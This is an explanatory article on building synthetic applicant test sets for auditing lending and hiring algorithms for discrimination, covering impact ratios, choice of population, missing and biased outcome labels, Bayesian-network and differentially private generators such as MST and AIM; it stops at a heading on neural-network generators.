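# Synthetic applicants for auditing algorithmic decisions: how test sets are built, how far they can be trusted, and what the law says

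## Why auditors test decision systems on invented applicants

A synthetic test set consists of invented applicant records that an auditor runs through a decision system to find out how it treats different groups. Auditors use these sets on systems that score loan applications, screen CVs or rank university candidates, mostly when they cannot get real applicants' records or when those records lack race, sex or disability. A statistical model or procedure, called the generator, produces the invented records, usually after learning from real ones. The main difficulty is making the invented applicants similar enough to real ones for the results to be meaningful.

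An outside auditor might want to know whether women fare worse than men under a lender's scoring system. The system uses an applicant's income, savings and occupation, and the form has no field for sex. The auditor has no applicant files, but she can send the system as many applications as she likes and see its decisions. She therefore has to invent applicants, and what she learns will depend on which ones she invents.

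### What the audit measures

An audit of decisions compares outcomes between groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. Suppose the auditor did have 300 applicants and the decision on each, and knew exactly who would repay.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
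| Approved | 120 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
| Applicants who would repay | 140 | 50 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 112 | 38 |
| Selection rate among those who would repay | 80% | 76% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision, here 120/200 = 0.60 for men and 45/100 = 0.45 for women. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. An *outcome label* is the recorded or assumed truth about an applicant, in this case whether he or she repays. The *equal opportunity difference* is the difference between two groups' selection rates among applicants with a good outcome label, here 76% − 80% = −4 percentage points.

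Women are a quarter less likely than men to get a loan, but women who would repay are nearly as likely to get one as men who would repay. Most of the gap comes from the make-up of the applicants, since 70% of the men would repay and only 50% of the women. The impact ratio therefore depends on who applies as well as on how the system decides. If 70 of the 100 women would repay, and the lender still approved 76% of the women who would repay and 14% of those who wouldn't, 57.4% of women would get a loan and the impact ratio would be 0.96.

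A ratio of 0.75 is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule, the usual threshold, because it is below 0.80. Four US federal agencies set out the rule in their 1978 guidelines on how employers may select staff. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), kept it in the 2024 edition of its regulations, with wide exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. The EEOC now plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, though auditors could still compute the ratio. The National Law Review reported that a final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, though the rule had not appeared at the time of the report.

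However, Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that US courts have mostly refused to treat the four-fifths rule as the test of disparate impact, the American term for a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. They also show how crude the rule is. If one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67 at both. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men. The courts therefore also look at statistical significance, meaning how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. Even at the larger firm, by a standard chi-squared test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

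### Why the real records are missing

Auditors struggle to get real applicants' files because lenders and employers guard them, partly to protect their customers' privacy and partly to protect their own interests. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the organisation under audit largely sets the terms of access, and that pressure from a company has ended some investigations. Even when an organisation is willing to share its data, the arrangements can be slow. In *Synthetic Data for Social Good* (2017), Howe, Stoyanovich and others report hearing from colleagues that a data-sharing agreement typically takes 18 months.

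The files auditors do receive often omit the characteristic they need to check, such as ethnicity or disability. The lender may never have asked about it, and in some places the law limits whether it may. Employers who hold such data about their staff may not want to share it. When firms ask people to volunteer the information, some decline, and they may differ from those who answer.

Bad results are easiest to fix before a product launches, but at that point it has no applicants to test. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates by having them play psychological games. To test a model before releasing it to a client, pymetrics computed the model's impact ratios on a test set of typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their sex and ethnicity, with equal numbers from each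 demographic group. The auditors read the source code and found the arithmetic correct. They could not directly check whether the players in the test set resembled the people who would apply for the client's job, since those players had applied for other jobs at other companies. The equal numbers do not themselves distort the results, because the auditor calculates each selection rate within one group. But the results could be misleading if, for example, the Black players in the database differ from the Black candidates who will apply. pymetrics told the auditors that it tests again on real applicants after launch, which is a sensible safeguard but comes too late to protect the first applicants.

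Records for old products are also incomplete, because a lender learns who repays only among the people it lent to and has no outcome label for anyone it refused. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this the selective labels problem and describes it as serious and often overlooked. A lender could get around it by approving a random sample of applicants regardless of score, but lenders rarely do this. Without such an experiment, nobody can compute the equal opportunity difference for the whole applicant pool from the lender's files alone. Inventing applicants does not solve the problem, because someone still has to assume their labels or learn them from the loans the lender made.

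Audits can also go wrong when a group has too few people in it. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using records of people on parole in the US state of Georgia. When the true gap between Black and white people was seven percentage points, more than a tenth of the 1,000-record samples showed the gap reversed, as did a quarter of the 500-record samples. An auditor with one of those samples would have reported bias against the wrong group. A generator can produce as many records as the auditor wants, but if it was trained on a handful of people, those records still repeat the patterns in that handful.

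### Four kinds of test data

*Historical records* show an auditor what happened to particular people, which can be enough to win a case. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the tax administration's system for detecting childcare-allowance fraud using only counts of its right and wrong decisions for each group. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the analysis was later used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The counts covered only past decisions, and the auditors could not test the system on new cases.

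Auditors use a *matched pair*, two applications that differ only in the signal of a protected attribute, to test whether the attribute itself changes the decision. In the best-known example, an experiment with fictitious CVs by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Testing discrimination in practice* interprets such studies as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision-maker directly uses race or sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan kept even the applicant's neighbourhood the same within a pair, so an employer who marked down certain neighbourhoods, and thereby most of the Black applicants, would have passed.

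*Population-matched synthetic records* are invented applicants whose features occur together as often as they do among the people who apply, or would apply, to the decision-maker being audited. Auditors use them to estimate the disparity that population would face. Zaccour and colleagues mention an early example from 2016, when Kristian Lum and William Isaac combined a synthetic population with police records to compare the output of PredPol, a predictive policing system, across racial groups.

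People often confuse matched pairs with population-matched records, because in both cases the auditor sends invented applicants to a system and compares decisions by group. The lender's system has no field for sex, so a man and a woman with the same income, savings and occupation always get the same answer. A thousand matched pairs would therefore give equal selection rates for men and women and an impact ratio of 1.00, which someone could report as comfortably passing the four-fifths rule. The ratio among actual applicants could still be 0.75, because the men and women who apply don't have identical finances. Conversely, a low ratio on population-matched records does not prove that the system uses sex, and a system that deducted points from every woman could have a ratio near 1.00 if the women who apply have larger savings. Matched pairs test for what US law calls disparate treatment, where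 a decision-maker treats someone differently because of a protected attribute, and population-matched records test for disparate impact.

*Deliberately biased or extreme records* test how a system behaves in rare cases. Howe and colleagues argue that random sampling may not produce the odd situations that occur in practice. They propose that auditors create them by stretching a distribution until it yields extreme values, or by including missing entries and impossible ones, such as an age of −2. They also suggest a group of strong candidates, nearly all white and one Black, to see whether the system rejects the Black candidate, which is in effect a matched-pair test within an artificial group. If a system rejects 90% of the women in a set like this, the auditor has reason to investigate, but she can't estimate how many women it rejects in ordinary use, because she chose these women for being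 unusual.

### Joint distribution and marginals

A population-matched set must reproduce how often traits occur together in the population. Suppose 100 men apply to the lender, and we sort them by income and savings.

| Men | High savings | Low savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Low income | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The four inner cells are the *joint distribution*, which is how often each combination of the features occurs. The totals along the edges are *marginals*, and each gives the distribution of one feature, ignoring the other. A marginal can also cover several features. Once the auditor adds occupation, the table above becomes the marginal for income and savings. An auditor can add up the cells to get the totals but can't work out the cells from the totals, because 25 men in every cell would give the same 50s.

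Suppose 100 women also apply, with the same totals but a weaker link between income and savings, so that the cells hold 30, 20, 20 and 30. The lender approves only people with both high income and high savings, so it approves 40 men and 30 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor who knows only the marginals might draw each invented applicant's income and savings separately, half high and half low, for both sexes. She would get about 25 people in every cell, and therefore about 25 approvals for each sex and an impact ratio of about 1.00. The disparity would be missing from her data even though each column, on its own, matches the real applicants.

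Howe and colleagues' own tool, DataSynthesizer, can work this way. In independent attribute mode, it draws each column separately from that column's histogram, with some noise to protect privacy. In their demonstration data, marital status and family relationship were moderately associated. That association disappeared in the synthetic copy, as they expected. They offer the mode for cases where modeling the links between columns would take too much computation or more data than is available.

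This problem is common because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Ten income bands, ten savings bands, twenty occupations and two sexes already make 4,000 combinations, and a file of 300 applicants leaves at least 3,700 of them empty.

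## Which applicants the test set should represent

A joint distribution describes a particular group of people, so an auditor has to choose the group before she can match its distribution. For a lender or an employer, she has five main groups to choose from.

| Population | What the audit then estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| General population | How the system would treat everyone in an area if they all applied | Many of them never would apply, or couldn't |
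| People eligible to apply | How it would treat everyone who meets the formal requirements | Available data may not show who meets them |
| Past applicants | How it would have treated the people who applied before | Earlier recruitment shaped who they were |
| Future applicants | How it will treat people once it is in use | Nobody has records of them yet |
| People already accepted | How it would treat existing borrowers or staff | The people turned down are missing |

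A system can pass or fail depending on whether the test set represents the general population or the people who apply. Suppose 80% of group A meet a lender's fixed rule, both in the general population and among applicants. Of 1,000 people in group B, 600 would meet the rule and 400 wouldn't. Those who wouldn't are less likely to apply, so 540 of the 600 apply but only 210 of the 400. The lender therefore approves 540 of 750 applicants from group B, or 72%. The impact ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 in the general population and 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 among applicants, so the rule meets the four-fifths threshold only when tested on applicants.

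Both figures are correct. The 0.90 describes how the lender treats its applicants, and the 0.75 describes how its rule would affect the whole community, including people who didn't apply.

The difference can also go the other way. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (2020) describes an employer that matches its hires to the wider population. Group B makes up 25% of both the population and the hires, so the hires look balanced. But group B makes up 35% of the applicants, so its hiring rate is only about 62% of the rate for other applicants, well below four-fifths.

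For most audits of disparate impact, future applicants are the natural target because they are the people the system will affect, though courts may define the relevant pool differently. Recent applicants are usually the best available stand-in, but they are not a neutral sample. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) gives the example of a CV filter whose applicants reflect years of recruiting men from privileged educational backgrounds. That unfairness happened before anyone applied, so an audit of the applicants can't detect it. An auditor who suspects something similar should also test the people who were eligible to apply.

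The system under audit can affect who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job candidates who must pass an automated screen and then a costly trial period. For each group, the firm publishes the share of people passing the screen who are qualified. Candidates apply only if that share is at least as large as the cost of the trial, counting a job as worth 1. If the trial costs 0.5, a group with a share of 0.6 applies and a group with a share of 0.4 does not. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a firm's choice of screening model can determine whether each group applies. Real candidates rarely have such precise information, and the paper's experiments simulated candidates' choices. Still, a system that drove away most of group B could have a good impact ratio among the people who still applied.

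### Borrowed populations and borrowed thresholds

An auditor without the lender's records can get a badly wrong estimate if she tests the model on a different population. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In California, the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by one percentage point. When residents of another state were used instead, the estimate of this gap was off by about 13 points on average.

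They take 20 points as the largest gap the four-fifths rule allows, and report that six states, including Utah and Nebraska, would have led the auditor to the wrong conclusion. That cut-off is lenient, because a 20-point gap gives a ratio of 0.80 only if everyone in the better-off group is selected. If half of that group is selected, the rule allows a gap of only 10 points, which is smaller than the average error.

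Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that fairness figures can differ by 10 percentage points between two fairly similar populations, even if no type of person's share differs by more than 10 points. The proof concerns contrived cases, but the state comparison suggests that the figures can also differ badly between ordinary populations.

Differences over time may matter less than differences between places. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced datasets covering every US state over several years, reports that fairness measures varied greatly by state but seemed more stable over time than predictive accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for auditors who use last year's applicants to represent next year's, although the datasets don't describe any particular lender's applicants.

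The threshold for calling a system unfair may not carry over to a new population either. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) simulated cities in which they knew which decision systems were fair. Their measure compares people of similar merit who live in areas with different shares of the protected group. Even a fair system doesn't score zero, because outcomes cluster geographically for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets, and some clusters coincide by chance with areas where the protected group lives. A threshold set in one city and used in another flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems as unfair. Setting the threshold separately for each population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%, but the audit then caught 22.4% of unfair systems instead of 27.4%. Both detection rates are low, so passing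 such an audit is weak evidence that a system is fair.

### The discrimination stress test

If the result depends so much on the population, a regulator could choose the population. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) proposes a "discrimination stress test" for lenders that set prices by algorithm. Before the lender uses its pricing rule, the regulator applies the rule to a population it has chosen and checks whether the prices differ too much between groups. The proposal is based on the bank stress tests that the US introduced in 2009, in which banks report how they would cope with an economic scenario written by the Federal Reserve. The idea works for algorithms because a fixed rule gives a price for anyone, real or invented, whereas a regulator checking a human broker's prices has to wait for actual borrowers.

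The regulator would also have to decide which applicants count as "similarly situated". If that means having the same income, credit score and job tenure, the rule still allows Hispanic and white applicants to pay different prices on average, as long as the difference comes from those three things. The more characteristics the regulator includes, the less likely it is to find a disparity. It would also have to set a tolerance, the largest remaining difference it will accept.

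Gillis and Spiess use data on mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990 to illustrate how the choice of applicants can change a test's result. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict which borrowers would default, and applied it to applicants in Suffolk County, which covers some of the more urban parts of the area, and in more rural parts. The predicted risks of white, Black and Hispanic applicants had similar distributions in the rural parts but quite different ones in Suffolk County. A lender that set its prices from these predictions would therefore seem to treat racial groups much alike if tested on the rural applicants, but very differently if tested on those in Suffolk County.

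The original data recorded who got a mortgage but not who defaulted, so Gillis and Spiess had to simulate the defaults. They matched the overall default rate to published figures and assumed that race had no direct effect. They warn readers not to treat the numbers as real-world findings. The simulation still shows that a single rule can produce very different disparities in two populations, because the other characteristics that predict default are linked to race more strongly in one of them. A regulator can't use it to estimate how large the difference would be for actual borrowers.

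They suggest that regulators choose the population to suit their purpose. To learn how a lender affects the communities it serves, a regulator should use people from those communities. To compare lenders, it should use the same population for all of them, because otherwise a lender might look better only because its customers are different. These aims can conflict. A rural lender might fail on a common population that includes Suffolk County even though its own customers would see almost no disparity. But an automated rule is easy to run twice, so a regulator could use a common population to compare lenders and a local one to estimate the effect on each lender's customers.

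The stress test would also help when lenders lack data on race. Gillis and Spiess note that US mortgage lenders had to collect it but that other kinds of lender had no equivalent duty. The regulator's population would already include race, so the lender wouldn't need to ask its customers.

Whoever chooses the population may be able to choose the verdict. In the example with groups A and B, the lender would want to use applicants, which gives 0.90, and a campaign group would want the general population, which gives 0.75. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, point out that the choice of groups, outcomes and population defines an audit's claim before any statistical analysis begins. Jafta and colleagues address a related choice. They want the regulator to decide which people count as comparable, and how much regional variation counts as legitimate, before anyone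 examines the outcomes. The regulator would consult subject experts and affected people on who is comparable. Jafta and colleagues argue that a choice made afterwards could produce any verdict someone wanted. The same is true of the population, so the auditor should name it and give her reasons before she sees any decisions.

A lender with a copy of the test records could also adjust its rule until those particular people got similar prices, without changing much for anyone else. Gillis and Spiess therefore suggest keeping the exact records secret, much as the Federal Reserve hides and periodically changes the details of its bank tests. A larger test set reduces a company's room to behave differently outside the audited records but does not eliminate it, as Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing*.

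If the regulator keeps the test records secret, a lender that fails the test can't check whether they represent an unusual population of applicants. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing whom the records represent and how it made them, without releasing the records themselves.

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) avoids picking one population by computing the worst fairness figure over all populations within a set distance of the sample. In 10,000 trials, each on a fresh sample of 1,000 records from a home-equity credit dataset, this worst-case figure usually exceeded the true disparity, as a cautious estimate should. The method is useful when the auditor has a rough idea of who will apply, but she still has to choose the distance, and a large enough distance will make almost any system look unfair.

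### Applicants whose outcomes nobody knows

An auditor who only wants an impact ratio needs to choose only the population and its features, because the ratio is calculated from counts of decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that gaps in selection rates can be measured without outcome labels, while other fairness measures require them. The equal opportunity difference, for example, requires outcome labels, and the lender's files have none for the applicants it refused.

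The share of applicants whose outcomes are unknown can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans with a known result, and 8,644 of those borrowers defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. If all of them had repaid, the default rate for the whole pool would be about 2%, and if none had, it would be about 89%. The true rate is surely somewhere in between, but nobody can work it out from the records alone.

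A statistical model could fill in the missing labels by finding borrowers who resemble each refused applicant, but many of LendingClub's refused applicants resembled no borrower. Every loan went to someone with a credit score of at least 660, and fewer than half of the applications had a recorded score that high. A model would have to guess how people with lower scores would behave from the behaviour of people with higher ones. The records for refused applicants and borrowers also measure some things differently. For example, the loan amount for a refused applicant is the amount requested, while for a borrower it may be a smaller sum that LendingClub decided to lend. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* warns that filling in labels this way can amplify biases that come from which data are available.

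Testing only accepted applicants, whose outcomes the lender knows, can completely hide a difference between groups in wrongful refusals. In the earlier example with 300 applicants, the lender approved 112 men and 38 women who would repay. Its repayment files contain those people but not the 28 men and 12 women it wrongly refused. If the auditor runs the same system on those files, it will approve everyone who repaid, and the equal opportunity difference will be zero instead of −4 percentage points. A generator trained on the files would also leave out applicants like those who were wrongly refused.

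### Labels that record past discrimination

Repayment is at least the borrower's own action, whereas the label in hiring is usually another person's decision, such as whether a recruiter called the applicant back. If recruiters discriminated against older applicants, the labels will count some good ones as bad, and a system that copies the recruiters will look accurate. This is a form of measurement bias, where the recorded quantity is a flawed stand-in for the one that matters. In experiments with simulated data, *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) found that adjusting a model's scores after training could correct several kinds of bias, but not measurement bias in the label.

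*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) studied how much biased labels can distort an audit. It used a field experiment on age discrimination reported in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (Neumark, Burn and Button, 2015). The experimenters sent 40,208 fictitious CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. They kept the CVs comparable and varied the applicant's age, which was about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the youngest applicants and 14% of the two older groups combined.

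Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict the callbacks, as a firm might if it wanted to automate its recruiters' decisions. Each model selected the 16% of test CVs it rated highest, which matched the overall callback rate. They measured bias by the false positive gap, which is the younger applicants' false positive rate minus the older applicants' rate. The false positive rate is the share of applicants labelled "no callback" whom the model selected anyway, so a positive gap means bias against older people.

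They show with a small example why this gap depends on the labels. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older applicants have the label "no callback", and the model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older. The gap is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels makes the younger rate 45/120 = 0.375. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older applicants should have had callbacks, and the model selected 15 of those. Correcting their labels makes the older rate 5/80 = 0.0625. The gap is now 0.3125, although the model's decisions are the same.

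To correct the real labels, they first estimated how much age affected each applicant's chances. They trained a random forest on the callbacks and used it to make two predictions per CV, one with the applicant marked as younger and one as older. The difference is the estimated effect of being younger. They then changed one younger applicant's callback to a refusal, starting with the applicant who had the largest estimated effect, and changed one older applicant's refusal to a callback. They repeated this until both age groups had the same callback rate.

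They also tested a common remedy for bias, which is to randomly delete older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups have equal callback rates. The table gives the false positive gaps for random forests.

| Training data | Test labels | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | about 0.038 |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | about −0.031 |
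| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Repaired | about 0.042 |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | about 0.017 |

The deletion method seemed to have overcorrected when tested on the original labels, producing a slight bias against younger applicants, but repaired test labels showed a bias against older ones. The gap on repaired labels was larger still for a neural network, at 0.095. Repairing the training labels as well gave the smallest gap for the random forest, with a small loss of accuracy. Sariola and colleagues also removed older applicants with callbacks until discrimination in the data had roughly doubled. The deletion method's gap was then −0.038 on the original labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones.

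The repair procedure probably explains some of this change. It turns younger applicants' callbacks into refusals where age seems to have helped most, and a model trained on similar callbacks will tend to select those same applicants, who then count as false positives. The models were also weak, since given one CV with a callback and one without, they ranked the one with the callback higher only 58% or 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the article, the procedure changes the labels that discrimination most likely influenced, yet the published algorithm picks the older applicants with the *smallest* estimated effect of age. This may be a slip in the write-up, but if the code does the same, the new callbacks went to the older applicants whom age had harmed least. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of labels can reverse an audit's result, but 0.042 may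 not be the true gap.

The procedure also assumes that younger and older applicants should get equal callbacks. That is reasonable for these CVs because the experimenters made the applicants comparable apart from age. But Neumark and colleagues found strong evidence of discrimination against older women and considerably less against older men once they corrected for possible biases in the method. Sariola and colleagues pooled men and women, so their repair may have changed the labels of some men whom employers had treated fairly.

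The assumption is weaker in their other experiment, which imitates ordinary hiring data. Applicants who spoke Spanish got more callbacks, and in the original CVs speaking Spanish was unrelated to age. Sariola and colleagues dropped CVs until, in the most extreme version, 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke it. For the random forest, the deletion method's gap was then −0.08 on the original labels and 0.145 on the repaired ones. For the neural network, the gaps were −0.11 and 0.27. But younger applicants were now more likely than older ones to have a skill employers wanted. Fair employers might well have called more of them back, so a repair that forces equal callbacks treats the value of speaking Spanish as age discrimination. Whether that is appropriate depends on whether the job needs Spanish.

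With real applicants, the same question arises for every feature. Baumann and colleagues describe two opposing views: either measured differences between groups are real, or the groups are equal and any difference comes from biased measurement. The experimenters could justify equal callbacks because they wrote the CVs, but an auditor with real records, or synthetic ones modelled on them, has no guarantee that the groups are equal. Among the lender's 300 applicants, 140 of 200 men and 50 of 100 women would repay. To equalise those rates by the same method, she would have to relabel about 13 men as defaulters and 13 women as repayers. If the original labels were accurate, every change would be an error.

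## Generating applicants from a complete set of real records

An auditor's job is easiest when someone holds complete records, with protected attributes and reliable outcome labels. The holder may be unwilling to share them, though, and the auditor may not want to keep them. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that the auditor generate a synthetic copy as soon as she receives the real records and then delete the originals, so that she holds no sensitive data a hacker could steal.

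A generator learns the joint distribution of features from the real records, called the source records, and then draws new applicants from it. Even a large file has no records for most combinations of features, so every generator has to simplify the distribution. Generators differ mainly in which links between features they preserve.

### A network worked by hand

The simplest generator draws each feature separately, which loses every link between features. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, measured the effect by training classifiers on synthetic records and testing them on real ones. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a person with the outcome above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On census data about income, with 10,000 source records, classifiers scored 0.91 when trained on real records and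 0.51 when trained on records whose features were drawn separately.

A *Bayesian network* keeps some of the links between features. It is a diagram with arrows pointing to each feature from the features it depends on, and a table of probabilities for each feature. Suppose a lender's file has 1,000 applicants and three features: group, income band and approval history (whether any lender has approved the person before).

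| Group | Income | Applicants | Approved before | Share approved before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| A | Low | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| B | High | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| B | Low | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The graph has arrows from group to income, from group to history and from income to history. The probabilities come from the counts. Half of the applicants belong to group A. High earners make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The last column gives the chance of an earlier approval for each combination of group and income.

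Three random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.71, 0.35 and 0.82, determine an invented applicant's traits. The first is above 0.5, so the applicant belongs to group B. The second is below 0.4, so she has a high income. The third is above 0.7, so no lender has approved her before. A thousand applicants made this way will match the table above, apart from chance variation.

Without the arrow from group to history, history depends only on income. Of the 500 high earners, 410 have an earlier approval (82%), and of the 500 low earners, 190 do (38%). The network applies those two rates to both groups.

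| Share approved before | Real records | Network without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 90% | 82% |
| Group B, high income | 70% | 82% |
| Group A, low income | 50% | 38% |
| Group B, low income | 30% | 38% |
| All of group A | 74% | 64.4% |
| All of group B | 46% | 55.6% |

Groups with the same income no longer differ in earlier approvals. This is easy to miss because group A, with its higher incomes, still has more earlier approvals overall. Each feature's distribution is still right, and so are the tables of group by income and income by history. But if a lender approved only people with an earlier approval, an audit would report an impact ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.62.

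With dozens of features, an algorithm usually chooses the arrows. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, describe PrivBayes, which adds them one step at a time according to how much one feature reveals about another. The usual measure of this is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values and is zero if the features are unrelated. PrivBayes replaces this sum with a similar measure that needs less noise to protect privacy. PrivBayes also limits how many arrows can point to one feature, because a feature that depends on five others with ten bands each needs probabilities for 100,000 combinations of their values. DataSynthesizer, the tool by Howe and colleagues, uses the same approach in its correlated mode, which preserves the link between marital status and family relationship.

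### What differential privacy promises

A generator that follows its source records too closely can reveal facts about real people. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by requiring the generator to add randomness as it learns. McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021), in *Winning the NIST Contest*, give the standard definition. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a file into an output, such as a synthetic test set. Let D and D′ be two files that are identical except that one has an extra person's record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of files and every set S of possible outputs,

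Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε (epsilon) is 1 and δ (delta) is negligible, adding or removing one applicant's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. This limit is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1. If ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. Some papers define D and D′ as files in which one person replaces another. The same ε is then a stronger guarantee, so an auditor should check the definition before comparing two generators.

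Each calculation on the real file uses up part of a *privacy budget*, the total privacy loss that the holder will accept. Calculations on the output use none of it, because further processing keeps the privacy guarantee as long as it does not go back to the original data (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026, *Where to Intervene?*). Once the lender has fitted a differentially private generator, the auditor can draw a million applicants from it without further privacy loss.

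### Select, measure and generate

MST, named after the "maximum spanning tree" it builds, selects a small number of count tables, adds noise to their counts, and generates records that fit the noisy counts. An earlier version, which followed the same steps, won a 2018 contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

**Select.** MST starts with a noisy count of each feature on its own. For every pair of features, it then calculates how far the real table is from the one expected if the two were unrelated. In the example, if group and income were unrelated, each cell would hold 250 people. The real cells hold 300, 200, 200 and 300, so the differences add up to 200. The total is 280 for group and history, and 440 for income and history.

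MST then joins the features into a tree, a diagram without loops, so three features can have only two links. It chooses the links at random but strongly favours large differences, because always taking the largest could reveal something about an individual. Here it would almost certainly drop the link between group and income. Even with no noise in the counts, high earners would then make up 56% of group A and 44% of group B, instead of 60% and 40%. A tree also cannot represent a feature that depends on two others at once, as approval history does here.

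An auditor can partly avoid this problem, because MST lets the user name pairs of features that it must measure. McKenna and colleagues used this option for sex, city and wages because the contest scored entries partly on the gender wage gap. They observed that teams who designed their generators around the scoring criteria generally did better. An auditor should tell whoever runs the generator which comparisons she plans to make.

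**Measure.** MST adds random noise from a normal distribution to every count in the chosen tables. The contest version sets the standard deviation of the noise with this formula:

σ = [√ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ) + ε)] / ε

With ε = 1 and the contest's δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹², the noise scale σ is about 10.5. Tables measured in the same round share the privacy budget, so with nine equally weighted tables the noise on each count is √9 = 3 times as large, or about 31.

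Suppose one of the nine features is ethnicity, and the file has 1,500 applicants from the largest group and 8 from the smallest. If the noise is −20 for both, the counts become 1,480, which is off by just over 1%, and −12, which is impossible. If the noise is +20, the counts become 1,520 and 28, so the small group has more than tripled. The smaller count would come out negative about 40% of the time. The noise is the same size for both groups because it has to hide the presence of one person, who adds exactly one to a count however large the group is.

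The contest version also merges any value with a noisy count below three standard deviations, here about 94, into a single "other" category, which would almost certainly include the group of 8. At the end, it divides the "other" records evenly among the original values. If the merged groups had 8 and 60 members, each would end up with about 34, and both would have roughly the same distribution of income, whatever their real incomes were.

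Rare values may still be merged when less noise is added. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a second threshold for merging, set as a share of all records, because a large privacy budget would otherwise leave too many rare values for the generator to run efficiently.

In the **generate** step, MST has to reconcile the noisy tables, which usually contradict each other. In a demonstration with 1,000 records from the 1940 US census and a noise level of 50, McKenna and colleagues measured one table of sex by labour-force status and another of labour-force status by school attendance. The number of people outside the labour force came to 443 in the first table and 458 in the second. MST finds the distribution that comes closest to all the noisy tables without negative counts. If several distributions fit equally well, it takes the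 one that adds the least structure beyond the measured tables. It then rounds the fitted counts to whole people, which is more accurate than drawing people at random.

The demonstration also shows what can go wrong. The sample included 23 women in the labour force, but their noisy count was −21, so the fitted distribution had none. Nobody measured sex against school attendance directly, and the estimated number of women and girls at school was 219 when the true number was 103.

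McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) introduced AIM, which replaces MST's single selection with repeated rounds. The user first provides a *workload*, a weighted list of tables that the synthetic data should get right. In each round, AIM compares its current model with the real data and chooses, again with some randomness, a table that the model gets badly wrong. It measures that table with noise, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

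The choice depends on the weights, the remaining budget and the size of each table, since a table with thousands of cells can add more noise than information. AIM can include tables of three or more features, so it can keep dependencies that a tree has to drop. For example, an auditor could give a high weight to sex by income by repayment. In the designers' tests, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than that of the next best method. AIM also provides upper limits on the error in each table without any further loss of privacy. This is unusual, and valuable to someone who has to defend an audit.

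### Generators built from neural networks

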